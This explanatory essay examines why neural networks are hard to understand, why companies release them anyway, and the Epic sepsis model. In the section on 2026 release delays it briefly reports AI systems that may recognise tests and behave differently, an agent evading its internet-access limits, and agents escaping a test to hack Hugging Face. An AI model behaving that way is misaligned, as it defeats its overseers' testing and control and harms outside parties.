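An opinion piece from the Mises Institute, an American libertarian think tank, calls it odd to claim that we can't understand something we made, since engineers know exactly which numbers a network multiplies and adds. Even when a chatbot picks its next word partly at random, the computer generates the random numbers by a fixed procedure.

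That is all true, but you can know every step of a calculation without knowing what it accomplishes. Take the numbers 13 and 24. Keep halving the first, dropping any remainder, and double the second each time:

| Halved | Doubled |
|---|---|
| 13 | 24 |
| 6 | 48 |
| 3 | 96 |
| 1 | 192 |

The last step is to cross out the row with an even number on the left and add up what remains on the right, which gives 24 + 96 + 192 = 312. A child could follow these instructions perfectly without realising that they multiply 13 by 24. Someone who does realise it can predict the result for any other pair of numbers, and will notice if a slip produces 311.

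"It multiplies" is a short description that covers every pair of numbers. A trained network may have no such description, or it may have one that nobody has found. Running the network on every possible input wouldn't produce one. If the 46 facts in the pneumonia records were all yes-or-no questions, there would be about 70 trillion possible patients. A computer that scored a million of them per second would finish in a little over two years. The hospital would then have 70 trillion risk scores, and someone would still have to find the pattern about asthma in them.

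People struggle to follow the steps even in much smaller models. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, gave 1,000 participants models that researchers usually consider interpretable. The participants had to work out a model's output for a given input, and then its output if the input changed slightly. Their accuracy fell as the number of operations rose.

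The Mises Institute piece also argues that deep networks are the most understandable models of their data because they are the most accurate. But a pneumonia network can score well by recognising the hospital, and a doctor would then learn nothing about pneumonia from its accuracy.

### A chip that engineers already understood

Studying a system that already has a correct explanation helps show how much people can learn from complete access. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used standard methods from brain research to analyse a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. The chip has 3,510 transistors, which act as tiny switches, and is almost identical to the one in the Atari games console. Another team had photographed it under a microscope and worked out every connection, so a simulator could reproduce the state of every transistor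 while the console started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their wiring | Several apparent types | There is only one physical type |
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the rest stopped one or two | Transistors do simple jobs such as addition, and none belongs to a particular game |
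| Compare a transistor's activity with the brightness of the last pixel | A strong relation for a few transistors | The five examples shown have no direct connection with brightness |
| Predict one region's activity from another's past activity | Some real influences between regions | It missed others, such as one from the accumulator to the registers, two places where the chip stores numbers |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real but explain little about how the chip computes |

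The methods found plenty of structure in the chip, and some of it was correct, but the analyses fell far short of the explanation engineers give. Engineers explain the chip in levels. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders belong to a unit that carries out instructions from memory. Most computer science students learn this as undergraduates.

The experiment is partly to blame. The simulated console only started the games, and nobody played them. Jonas and Kording think that removing transistors would have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Researchers who study neural networks can choose inputs that isolate one behaviour, as Anthropic's researchers did when they replaced Texas with California. On the other hand, the 6502 had a tidy explanation to find because a small team had designed it in modules, which nobody does for a network. Cammarata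 may still be right that networks are tidier than most researchers thought.

In a research hospital's web post about the study, Washburn wrote that "manmade computing systems should be simpler to understand." The 6502 is fairly simple to someone who knows how its designers organised it. Measuring the finished chip did not recover that knowledge, and a trained network has no designer who could explain how it is organised.

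### Overrating what we understand

People overrate how well they understand even everyday objects. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they used examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding to teach participants a scale from 1 to 7, then asked them to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, participants wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items.

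People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Keil (2003) adds that participants were greatly surprised by their own ignorance. The later paper *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that explaining one thing also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand unrelated things, so some of the drop may be a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap.

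*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that the illusion may arise because people confuse knowing what a device does, or how to operate it, with knowing how its parts produce the result. This explanation fits the design stance. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works probably wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how radio waves work. A person who uses a chatbot every day may likewise feel that they know how it works because they know how to get good answers from it.

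A neural network is a harder case than a zipper, because an expert could explain the zipper. A bank's customer may assume that the bank understands the network, while the bank assumes that the vendor does. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, suggests that people may also believe they already know whatever they could easily look up or ask an AI about, and predicts that such illusions will grow as answers become easier to get.

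### When a plausible story ends the search

In 2020 Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists and other machine-learning staff at a large technology company use interpretability tools to examine a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 in 1994. The researchers, who included Caruana from the pneumonia work, had prepared six problems for them to find. For example, they had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, so the model's predictions jumped at 38.

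Some participants used a model that shows a separate graph for each input, and others used SHAP, a program that calculates Shapley values. On average they noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Only four noticed the jump at 38. Yet participants rated their confidence that they understood the graphs at 5.6 out of 7. The tool displayed the jump correctly, but one participant took this fault for a fact about income, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

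Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half of them saw explanations with the names of the inputs rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. This lowered their confidence in the model, but made no significant difference to their confidence in the explanations or to how ready they thought the model was for use. About two thirds of all participants rated the model highly for readiness. One participant, who saw the correct explanations, reasoned that widowed people earn more because they are likely to inherit. The same people might be more careful with a real product, since a survey rating didn't commit them to anything. More experienced participants also accepted the nonsensical explanations less often.

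Showing people the whole model doesn't reliably help either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people, most of whom estimated the prices of New York apartments with a formula's help. Some could see the formula and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for both groups. The simplest version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who saw this version were better at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. Their own estimates would have been more accurate if they had.

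The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms raised its predicted price by $700,000, which is absurd for such a small apartment. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among people who had read a warning that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd apartment.

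The participants were members of the public, and the experiments covered only one kind of task, so doctors or loan officers might behave differently. The researchers had chosen the apartment with three bathrooms because they could see from the formula where it would go wrong. A visible formula helps people who are looking for faults, even though it can distract people working through cases.

Language models can now replace the graphs with prose. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) has a language model turn Shapley values into a short story about a prediction. In one of its surveys, each question appears once with a story and once with a graph, to test whether the stories improve lay people's understanding of AI decisions. Comprehension is worth measuring, but a reader can understand an explanation and still miss a fault in the model. Kaur's participants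 made up their own stories about why people earn more at 38, and a fluent one from a language model might have made that fault even easier to accept.

### A few cases and a small repair

If a system seems simple, people may think a few examples are enough to reveal its rule. Jonas and Kording had only three games, so a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong could look specialized for that game. They point out that such a finding would be unlikely to hold for other games.

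People aren't always misled in this way. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) tested SHAP and another program that explains single predictions. More than three quarters of its 46 participants said the explanations did not give them enough information to judge a new case. In Kaur's study, 8 of the 11 participants recognised that explanations of 20 errors were too few to show them how to improve the model. That was the second-best result among the six problems, perhaps because the question drew attention to how few cases there were.

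People may also expect a small repair to have only small effects, as when an electrician replaces a fuse. Whether they are right depends on the model. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents a tool for editing models that add up a separate term for each input. In such a model, changing the term for one input, such as asthma, leaves the other terms unchanged.

In a neural network, a repair to one feature can damage others. If someone silenced the first neuron in the earlier example of three features on two neurons, A would disappear as intended. But B and C would then register at only three quarters of their proper strength, and a test of A alone would not reveal this. The 6502 is much tidier than a neural network, yet removing a single transistor still stopped all three games in 44% of cases. After a repair, developers therefore need to repeat even the tests that seem unrelated to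 the fault.

### The choices that people did make

Someone who accepts that nobody can read a model may make the opposite mistake and think no one is responsible for its decisions. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* recalls the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's warning, given two decades earlier, that responsibility is hard to assign when so many people work on a computer system, and that people are quick to blame the computer when something goes wrong. The system may also not be hard to read. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* notes that many organisations make decisions with simpler models, such as decision trees.

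The small bank's applicant with a score of 0.43 got her loan only because someone had set the cut-off at 0.5 rather than 0.4. Even a bank that couldn't explain the score could explain why it chose that cut-off and why it trained the model to predict default rather than, say, late payment.

In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) criticises a similar habit in science, which the paper calls the "theory-free ideal". This ideal holds that research should have as little theory in it as possible, and that machine learning achieves this by drawing conclusions from the data alone. Andrews replies that you cannot generalise from examples without assuming something about the cases you haven't seen, as David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century. Mathematically, no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all the patterns that data could follow, so a method can only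 succeed if its assumptions suit the data. If scientists deny that they have made assumptions, other people cannot examine those assumptions.

Andrews compares two cases. The first is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. Its designers gave it data on related proteins, framed the task as working out which parts of the protein lie close together, and added penalties for violating the known geometry of chemical bonds. They then compared its predictions with shapes that other scientists had found by experiment. In the second case, biologists compress measurements of thousands of genes into a flat plot and look for groups of similar cells. Supporters praise this method as free from human bias. In 2021 Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tried it on a shape they already knew, much as Jonas and Kording used a chip they already understood. The plot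 obscured the shape and showed groups that did not exist.

Two cases cannot prove that openly stated theory makes the difference between success and failure. Andrews also uses "theory" for almost any prior idea about the subject, so it is rather easy to show that no research is free of it. But the paper lists the stages where people's ideas come in, from framing the problem and collecting the data to designing, training and evaluating the model. That list applies to a bank as much as to a laboratory.

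## Why companies release systems before they understand them

People also choose when to put a model on sale. Each extra month of study costs a company money, because customers can't buy its product yet and may buy a rival's instead. But it also gives the company a chance to find something like the asthma rule before anyone gets hurt. A short formula shows how the two balance, and why a company may release a system it doesn't understand even if it has judged the risk correctly.

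### How long it pays to wait

Suppose a month's delay costs *d*. The model has a serious hidden fault with probability *p*, and after *t* months of study the chance that the fault is still there has fallen to *p* × e^(−*kt*). Here e is about 2.718 and *k* measures how quickly study works. At *k* = 0.5, each month removes about 39% of the remaining risk. If the company releases the model with the fault in it, the fault does harm worth *H*. The company bears a share *s* of that harm through lawsuits, refunds and lost customers, and other people bear the rest. Its expected cost is then

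cost = *d* × *t* + *s* × *H* × *p* × e^(−*kt*)

Another day of study pays for itself as long as it lowers the second term by more than it raises the first. The second term falls at a rate of *k* × *s* × *H* × *p* × e^(−*kt*) a month, so the company should stop studying when that rate has dropped to *d*. Solving for *t* gives

best delay = (1/*k*) × ln(*k* × *s* × *H* × *p* / *d*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the result is negative, the company does best to release at once.

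With invented values of *d* = $50 million, *H* = $2 billion, *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 0.5, the fraction inside the logarithm is 300/50 = 6 for a company that bears all the harm, and its best delay is 2 × ln 6, or 3.6 months. For a company that bears a fifth of the harm, the fraction is 1.2 and the best delay is 11 days.

| Situation | Best delay | Chance of the fault at release | Expected harm to everyone |
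|---|---|---|---|
| Company bears all the harm | 3.6 months | 5% | $100 million |
| Company bears a fifth | 11 days | 25% | $500 million |
| Bears all, and a rival doubles the cost of delay | 2.2 months | 10% | $200 million |
| Bears a fifth, and a rival doubles the cost of delay | None | 30% | $600 million |
| Bears all, but study works a fifth as fast | 1.8 months | 25% | $500 million |

The company that bears a fifth of the harm saves about $81 million by releasing after 11 days instead of 3.6 months, while the expected loss to other people rises by $320 million. It knows that the chance of a fault is one in four, but it releases the system anyway because other people will bear most of the loss.

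In the last row, which matters most for opaque systems, the company spends half as long studying a model that is harder to understand, because each month of study removes so little risk. If study reduced risk even more slowly, with *k* below about 0.083, even a company that bore all the harm would release at once. Opacity therefore makes a model harder to study and weakens the incentive to study it. Better tools for reading networks could lengthen the delay before release and make that time more productive, but only up to a point, since a loan score with two parameters doesn't take four months to examine.

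The share *s* depends on both the law and the size of the company. Before selling shares in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that people could sue it over harm from its models and that its insurance might not be enough, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $5 trillion of harm could pay for at most a fifth of it, however strict the courts were.

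The formula assumes that the company knows *p*, but the previous section gave reasons to think that people overrate how well they understand a system. A company that bears all the harm but believes *p* is 0.1 when it is 0.3 would wait only 1.4 months and release with a 15% chance of the fault. The formula also assumes that enough study will find any fault, but no amount of testing on the hospital's old records would have exposed the asthma rule.

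The formula also omits some reasons to release earlier. A company can learn from use, start with a few customers, and withdraw a bad version, as OpenAI did with an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025. The formula counts delay only as a cost to the company, although patients also lose if a good detector reaches their hospital late. These reasons are strong only where the harm is small and easy to undo.

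One company's accident can also hurt the others. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the prospectus's warning that a serious incident at any frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation for the whole industry. The industry therefore has a shared reason to be careful, but a single company has much less reason to wait, because its own delay would not prevent a rival's accident.

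### When rivals answer each other

In the table, the rival acts once and the company adjusts, but real rivals adjust in turn. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) works out the equilibrium of such a contest.

In one model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with an enmity of 1 considers another team's success as bad as a disaster. The higher *μ* is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

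The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that trims its safety by a small amount *x* raises its chance of winning by *x*/*μ*, and winning is worth safety × enmity more to it than losing. But if it would have won anyway, it now has an extra chance *x* of causing a disaster. The teams stop trimming when the gain equals the loss:

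(*x*/*μ*) × safety × enmity = *x*/*n*, so safety = *μ* / (*n* × enmity)

or 1, if the formula gives more than 1. With *μ* = 2 and an enmity of 1, two teams take every precaution, but five teams settle at a safety level of 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know more, and these give the following chances of disaster at *μ* = 2:

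| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Each team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams, and usually when there are fewer teams. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for a lot. Extra teams then reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. The researchers were surprised to find that the race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team always wins, but it can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. AI companies are probably closest to this last case, since they publish test scores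 for each new model and anyone can try a rival's product.

Every team in this model suffers fully from any disaster, so no team can cut precautions and leave the harm to others. If the model is roughly right, a law that made companies pay for all the harm they cause would lengthen the delays in the first table but might not end a race.

It is unclear how far this applies. The paper assumes that the first powerful AI will transform the world, so its race happens once and has one winner. Companies that sell competing chatbots lose some customers by coming second, but they can release something better a few months later. A reader on the forum LessWrong raised a different objection in *ai arms race*, arguing that systems need a certain amount of safety to be any use in the real world. That is true of faults that customers can see, such as a chatbot ignoring its instructions, because the product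 won't sell. But a pneumonia detector that recognises the hospital might sell very well, because customers can't see that fault.

### What the buyer can see

Suppose a hospital would pay up to $500,000 for a pneumonia detector whose maker had confirmed that it doesn't rely on shortcuts in the training data, and up to $300,000 for one whose maker hadn't checked. Both kinds score equally well on their makers' own tests, and the hospital can't tell them apart. If the market is split evenly between the two, a detector is worth $400,000 to the hospital on average, so it won't pay more than that.

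Suppose a carefully made detector costs $420,000 to produce and a carelessly made one costs $250,000. A careful maker would lose at least $20,000 on every sale, so it leaves the market or stops being careful. Once the hospital realises this, it will pay no more than $300,000. The hospital and a careful maker would both be better off with a sale at $460,000, but the maker cannot prove that its detector was carefully made.

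External validation can provide some evidence that a system works, but it can miss a shortcut the model has learned if that shortcut works at many hospitals. Using the product may not reveal the fault either. If the fault harms one patient in 10,000, a hospital that examines 500 patients a year can expect one case in twenty years, but it will notice the product's price and speed right away. The buyer is also often not the person who gets hurt. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model, for example, may never learn which of the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans.

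The market for language models shows at least part of this pattern. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that the price of processing text fell by 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI cut its prices by 80% in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April.

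Customers don't choose on price alone, though, since Anthropic still took nearly two thirds of the money that Vercel's customers spent. They presumably paid for better answers, and nothing in those figures suggests that they paid for an explanation of how Claude reaches them. Anthropic's sales method doesn't depend on such an explanation either. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the prospectus on how people try Claude on their own, like it, and then press their employers to adopt it.

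Some buyers need to know how a model reaches its decisions. A lender with a legal duty to give reasons for a refusal takes a legal risk, at the least, if it uses a model whose reasons nobody can state, and it can turn down a vendor who has no explanation to offer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a wider claim. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he told Fortune that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and "easily understood" could mean only that the model does what it is told. But if he is right, customers lower *d* for companies that take longer and can show what the extra time achieved.

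### What a month is worth

The $50 million in the example was invented, but Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of the real figure for a frontier developer. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, it took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $5.6 billion a month. That was 45% more than in the previous quarter, or growth of about 13% a month.

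If all this growth came from new models and every launch slipped by a month, monthly revenue would be about $650 million lower for as long as the company stayed a month behind. Computing cost 55% of revenue in the first half of the year, so the shortfall after computing costs would be about $290 million a month.

This figure is probably too high, because customers also find new uses for models they already have. But Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of one recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. With *d* at $290 million and the other numbers unchanged, a company that bore all the harm would wait two days. However, a fault in a model with that many users could do far more than $2 billion of harm. At $20 billion, the company would wait 4.7 months. So high revenue alone doesn't determine how long a company waits, and the share of the harm it bears matters just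 as much as before.

Fixed costs add to the pressure. Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, regardless of its sales. Contracts that it could cancel or is still planning would nearly double that total. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that customers mostly pay by use, so slow growth could leave the company short of cash. But Zvi points out that it had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still had more than $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. A few months' delay would hardly have bankrupted Anthropic, but it would have put the company's position against OpenAI and Google at risk.

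Anthropic warns in its prospectus, Yeni Şafak reports, that its precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* quotes a warning that, as Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research, its models may improve faster than its ability to make them safe. New models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them, and it may discover some of their abilities only after release. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* adds that testing is also limited because a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. In terms of the formula, *k* may be falling while *d* rises.

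Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that investors can't later sue them for not disclosing them. The warnings therefore don't show how likely Anthropic thinks these dangers are. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work. That figure may be more informative, but it is also hard to judge, because studying how a network works may need more staff time than computing power, and one week may not be typical.

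### Less time for tests, fewer promises

Prices and revenues show that companies are under commercial pressure. It is harder to tell whether the pressure has changed what they do, because outsiders seldom see how companies decide to release a system.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, as summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but now sometimes had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. One tester called this reckless. Some researchers said that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. Eight people who knew about the matter told the newspaper that the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to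 *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

When a journalist asked about the story the following week, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, its rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities. That answer doesn't contradict the reports of shorter testing times. A week could still be enough to test a small change to a model that the company has already tested at length, and automated tests can cover a lot in that time. But the eight people were also talking about the quality of the testing, which is harder to explain away. They were anonymous, however, and may not be representative, since people who are satisfied with a company's tests rarely contact a newspaper.

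It is unclear why OpenAI shortened the tests. The coverage mentions the change alongside competition from Google, Meta and xAI, and the timing model predicts that a company facing such competition would shorten its tests. But a company would also do this if it had found a quicker way to run them, or had come to think that the old ones found little. The eight people know how many days they had for testing, but they may not know the executives' reasons.

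In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to release a model that it found too risky until it had suitable safeguards. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a new version of the policy removed the commitment to pause on 24 February 2026. The company replaced it with a "roadmap" of safety goals that it describes as nonbinding, regular risk reports, and outside review in certain cases. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change to TIME, saying that it made no sense for the company to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

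This is the reasoning of a team in the race model. If the others won't slow down, a team that slows down loses the race without making the outcome safer, and may make it more dangerous if the likely winner is careless. The argument has some merit, but it also justifies whatever the company would have done for money, and Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month. People outside the company can't tell from this argument how much each consideration counted.

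Anthropic said in a June 2026 report that it would still pause if its frontier rivals verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Zvi reads the prospectus the same way, except that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whether or not others follow.

Anthropic had already changed one promise as the time to keep it approached. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the 2023 policy sorted models into safety levels and promised to define level 4 by the time a model reached level 3. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections, without the detailed warning signs for level 4 that it had promised. The company replied that the 2023 text was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work, and that the current policy does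 contain thresholds for level 4. Perhaps the first version was badly designed, as first versions tend to be. Still, a promise does little to discourage an early release if the company can rewrite it when keeping it becomes expensive.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity. The law therefore does not oblige Anthropic to put shareholders first. The pressure to release systems early comes from the market, and the directors have some freedom to resist it.

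The timing of a release proves little about how much a company tested the model. On September 12, 2026, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. A week later, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cited three sources who said that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its IPO to counter the success of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 came out three days later. If the sources are right, competition influenced the date. That doesn't mean Anthropic tested the model less than it otherwise would have, since a company can also hold a finished model until a convenient moment.

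People inside the companies are also worried. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources who know about the internal debates. The sources told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale, and that researchers haven't found a technical way to control the most advanced ones. Several employees think executives have lost touch with how serious the risks are, and some who know what a release would mean fear that profit will come before safety.

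The staff's fear about what executives will do isn't evidence of what executives have done. But these staff know more about the models than any outsider, and many would probably gain from a successful launch, which makes their worry more credible. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it may hold back even when this costs it money, and that it had delayed the training of a recent model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly praised a proposal by his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for industry-wide limits. The most powerful models in the report were still unreleased, which is partial evidence against the fear.

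### The delays of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up time and sales. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did badly in safety evaluations. The company had planned a public release for October. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and in September it announced a broader pause after an agent got around the limits on its internet access. Anthropic said in August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

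Anthropic also delayed the start of training for a new frontier model by more than a month, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). If a month is worth anything like $290 million to such a company, these decisions were expensive. They show that a frontier developer will not always release a system it could sell.

The timing model predicts a delay when the expected harm to the company is high enough. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. After an incident like that, a developer has good reason to raise its estimate of *p*, and because regulators and customers are watching, it can expect to bear more of the harm next time. Both changes lengthen the best delay, even for a company that cares only about profit. A company that cared about the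 public for its own sake would also have paused, so we can't infer OpenAI's motives from the pauses.

Reports can also differ about a company's motives. OpenAI put off its own sale of shares, and the Los Angeles Times connects the delay with mounting safety risks. Yeni Şafak reports that the company first wanted to see how investors received Anthropic, though both explanations may be true.

The delays also had limited aims. Anthropic spent its month protecting its new model from theft, and OpenAI's pauses were meant to keep agents within their set limits. A company could achieve both and still be unable to explain its model's decisions, such as why it refused a customer a loan.

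## What happened when poorly understood systems were put to use

Most of the models that companies held back in 2026 had not yet reached the public, but four earlier systems had. There is enough research or paperwork on each for outsiders to ask what it relied on, who could have known, what kind of opacity hid it, and whether commercial pressure is documented or only presumed. Researchers or the company itself described what went wrong with three of them. A lawsuit over the fourth had not come to trial by August 2026.

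### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Sepsis is organ damage caused by an extreme reaction to an infection, and about one in three patients who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. Epic Systems, whose medical-records software serves about half of American patients, released a model in 2018 that gives every hospital patient a new sepsis risk score several times an hour. By 2021 it was running at hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

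Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened, because a warning is of little use by then. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 reported in Epic's information sheet.

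Of every 1,000 stays in the study, about 70 involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in nearly 200 stays, and about 23 of those patients (12%) had sepsis. It missed the other 47 sepsis cases, or two thirds of them all.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap. Epic had used hospital bills to decide which past patients had sepsis, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh points out that the model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would notice sepsis, which they sometimes miss. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so an order for them could raise a patient's score even though whoever placed it already suspected an infection.

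A later Michigan study measured how much the timing mattered. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) gives the results for 77,000 adults:

| Scores included | Chance that a patient with sepsis scored higher than one without |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 87% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
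| Only before anyone ordered a blood culture | 53% |

You would expect some of this fall from any model, since patients look healthier before they become septic, but 53% is barely better than guessing. The researchers suspect the model picked up the clinicians' suspicion of sepsis from the tests and treatments in the record, much as the pneumonia model could use a missing blood test.

Epic knew how it had defined sepsis, and its customers could have found out. The model was a logistic regression, the same kind of weighted score as the small bank's. Epic said in TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* that hospital administrators could see the full formula and all the inputs. The model was opaque to patients and outside researchers because the formula was kept secret from them, and a statistician with the formula could have understood the model.

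But secrecy doesn't explain why the hospitals didn't test the model. The formula would show that antibiotics raise the score, but you have to run the model on real patients to learn how often its alerts come too late. The first independent test appeared three years after the release. Before then, Michigan's nurses had complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. But COVID-19 had just filled the wards with very sick people, so the complaints weren't clear evidence of a fault in the model.

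Epic replied that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it, and that the researchers had picked a threshold that produces many false alarms. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. That matters for those patients, but they account for only about 7% of the roughly 2,700 stays with sepsis, a small benefit from a system that raises an alert in nearly one stay in five. Singh agreed that Epic's analysis was not wrong given its definition of sepsis, but he thought that definition was the wrong one for hospitals and patients.

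*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUCs for the Epic sepsis model ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the model in two county emergency departments, where it caught 14.7% of cases and gave a median warning of zero minutes.

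There is some evidence of commercial pressure on hospitals to adopt the model, but not of pressure to release it early. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* summarises an investigation by STAT, a health news site, which reported that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its algorithms. Epic replied that it does not charge for the sepsis model and that hospitals could qualify for the payments with another company's model. It also cited falls in sepsis deaths of 22% at one health system and 7% at another, though other improvements in care made at the same time may have contributed.

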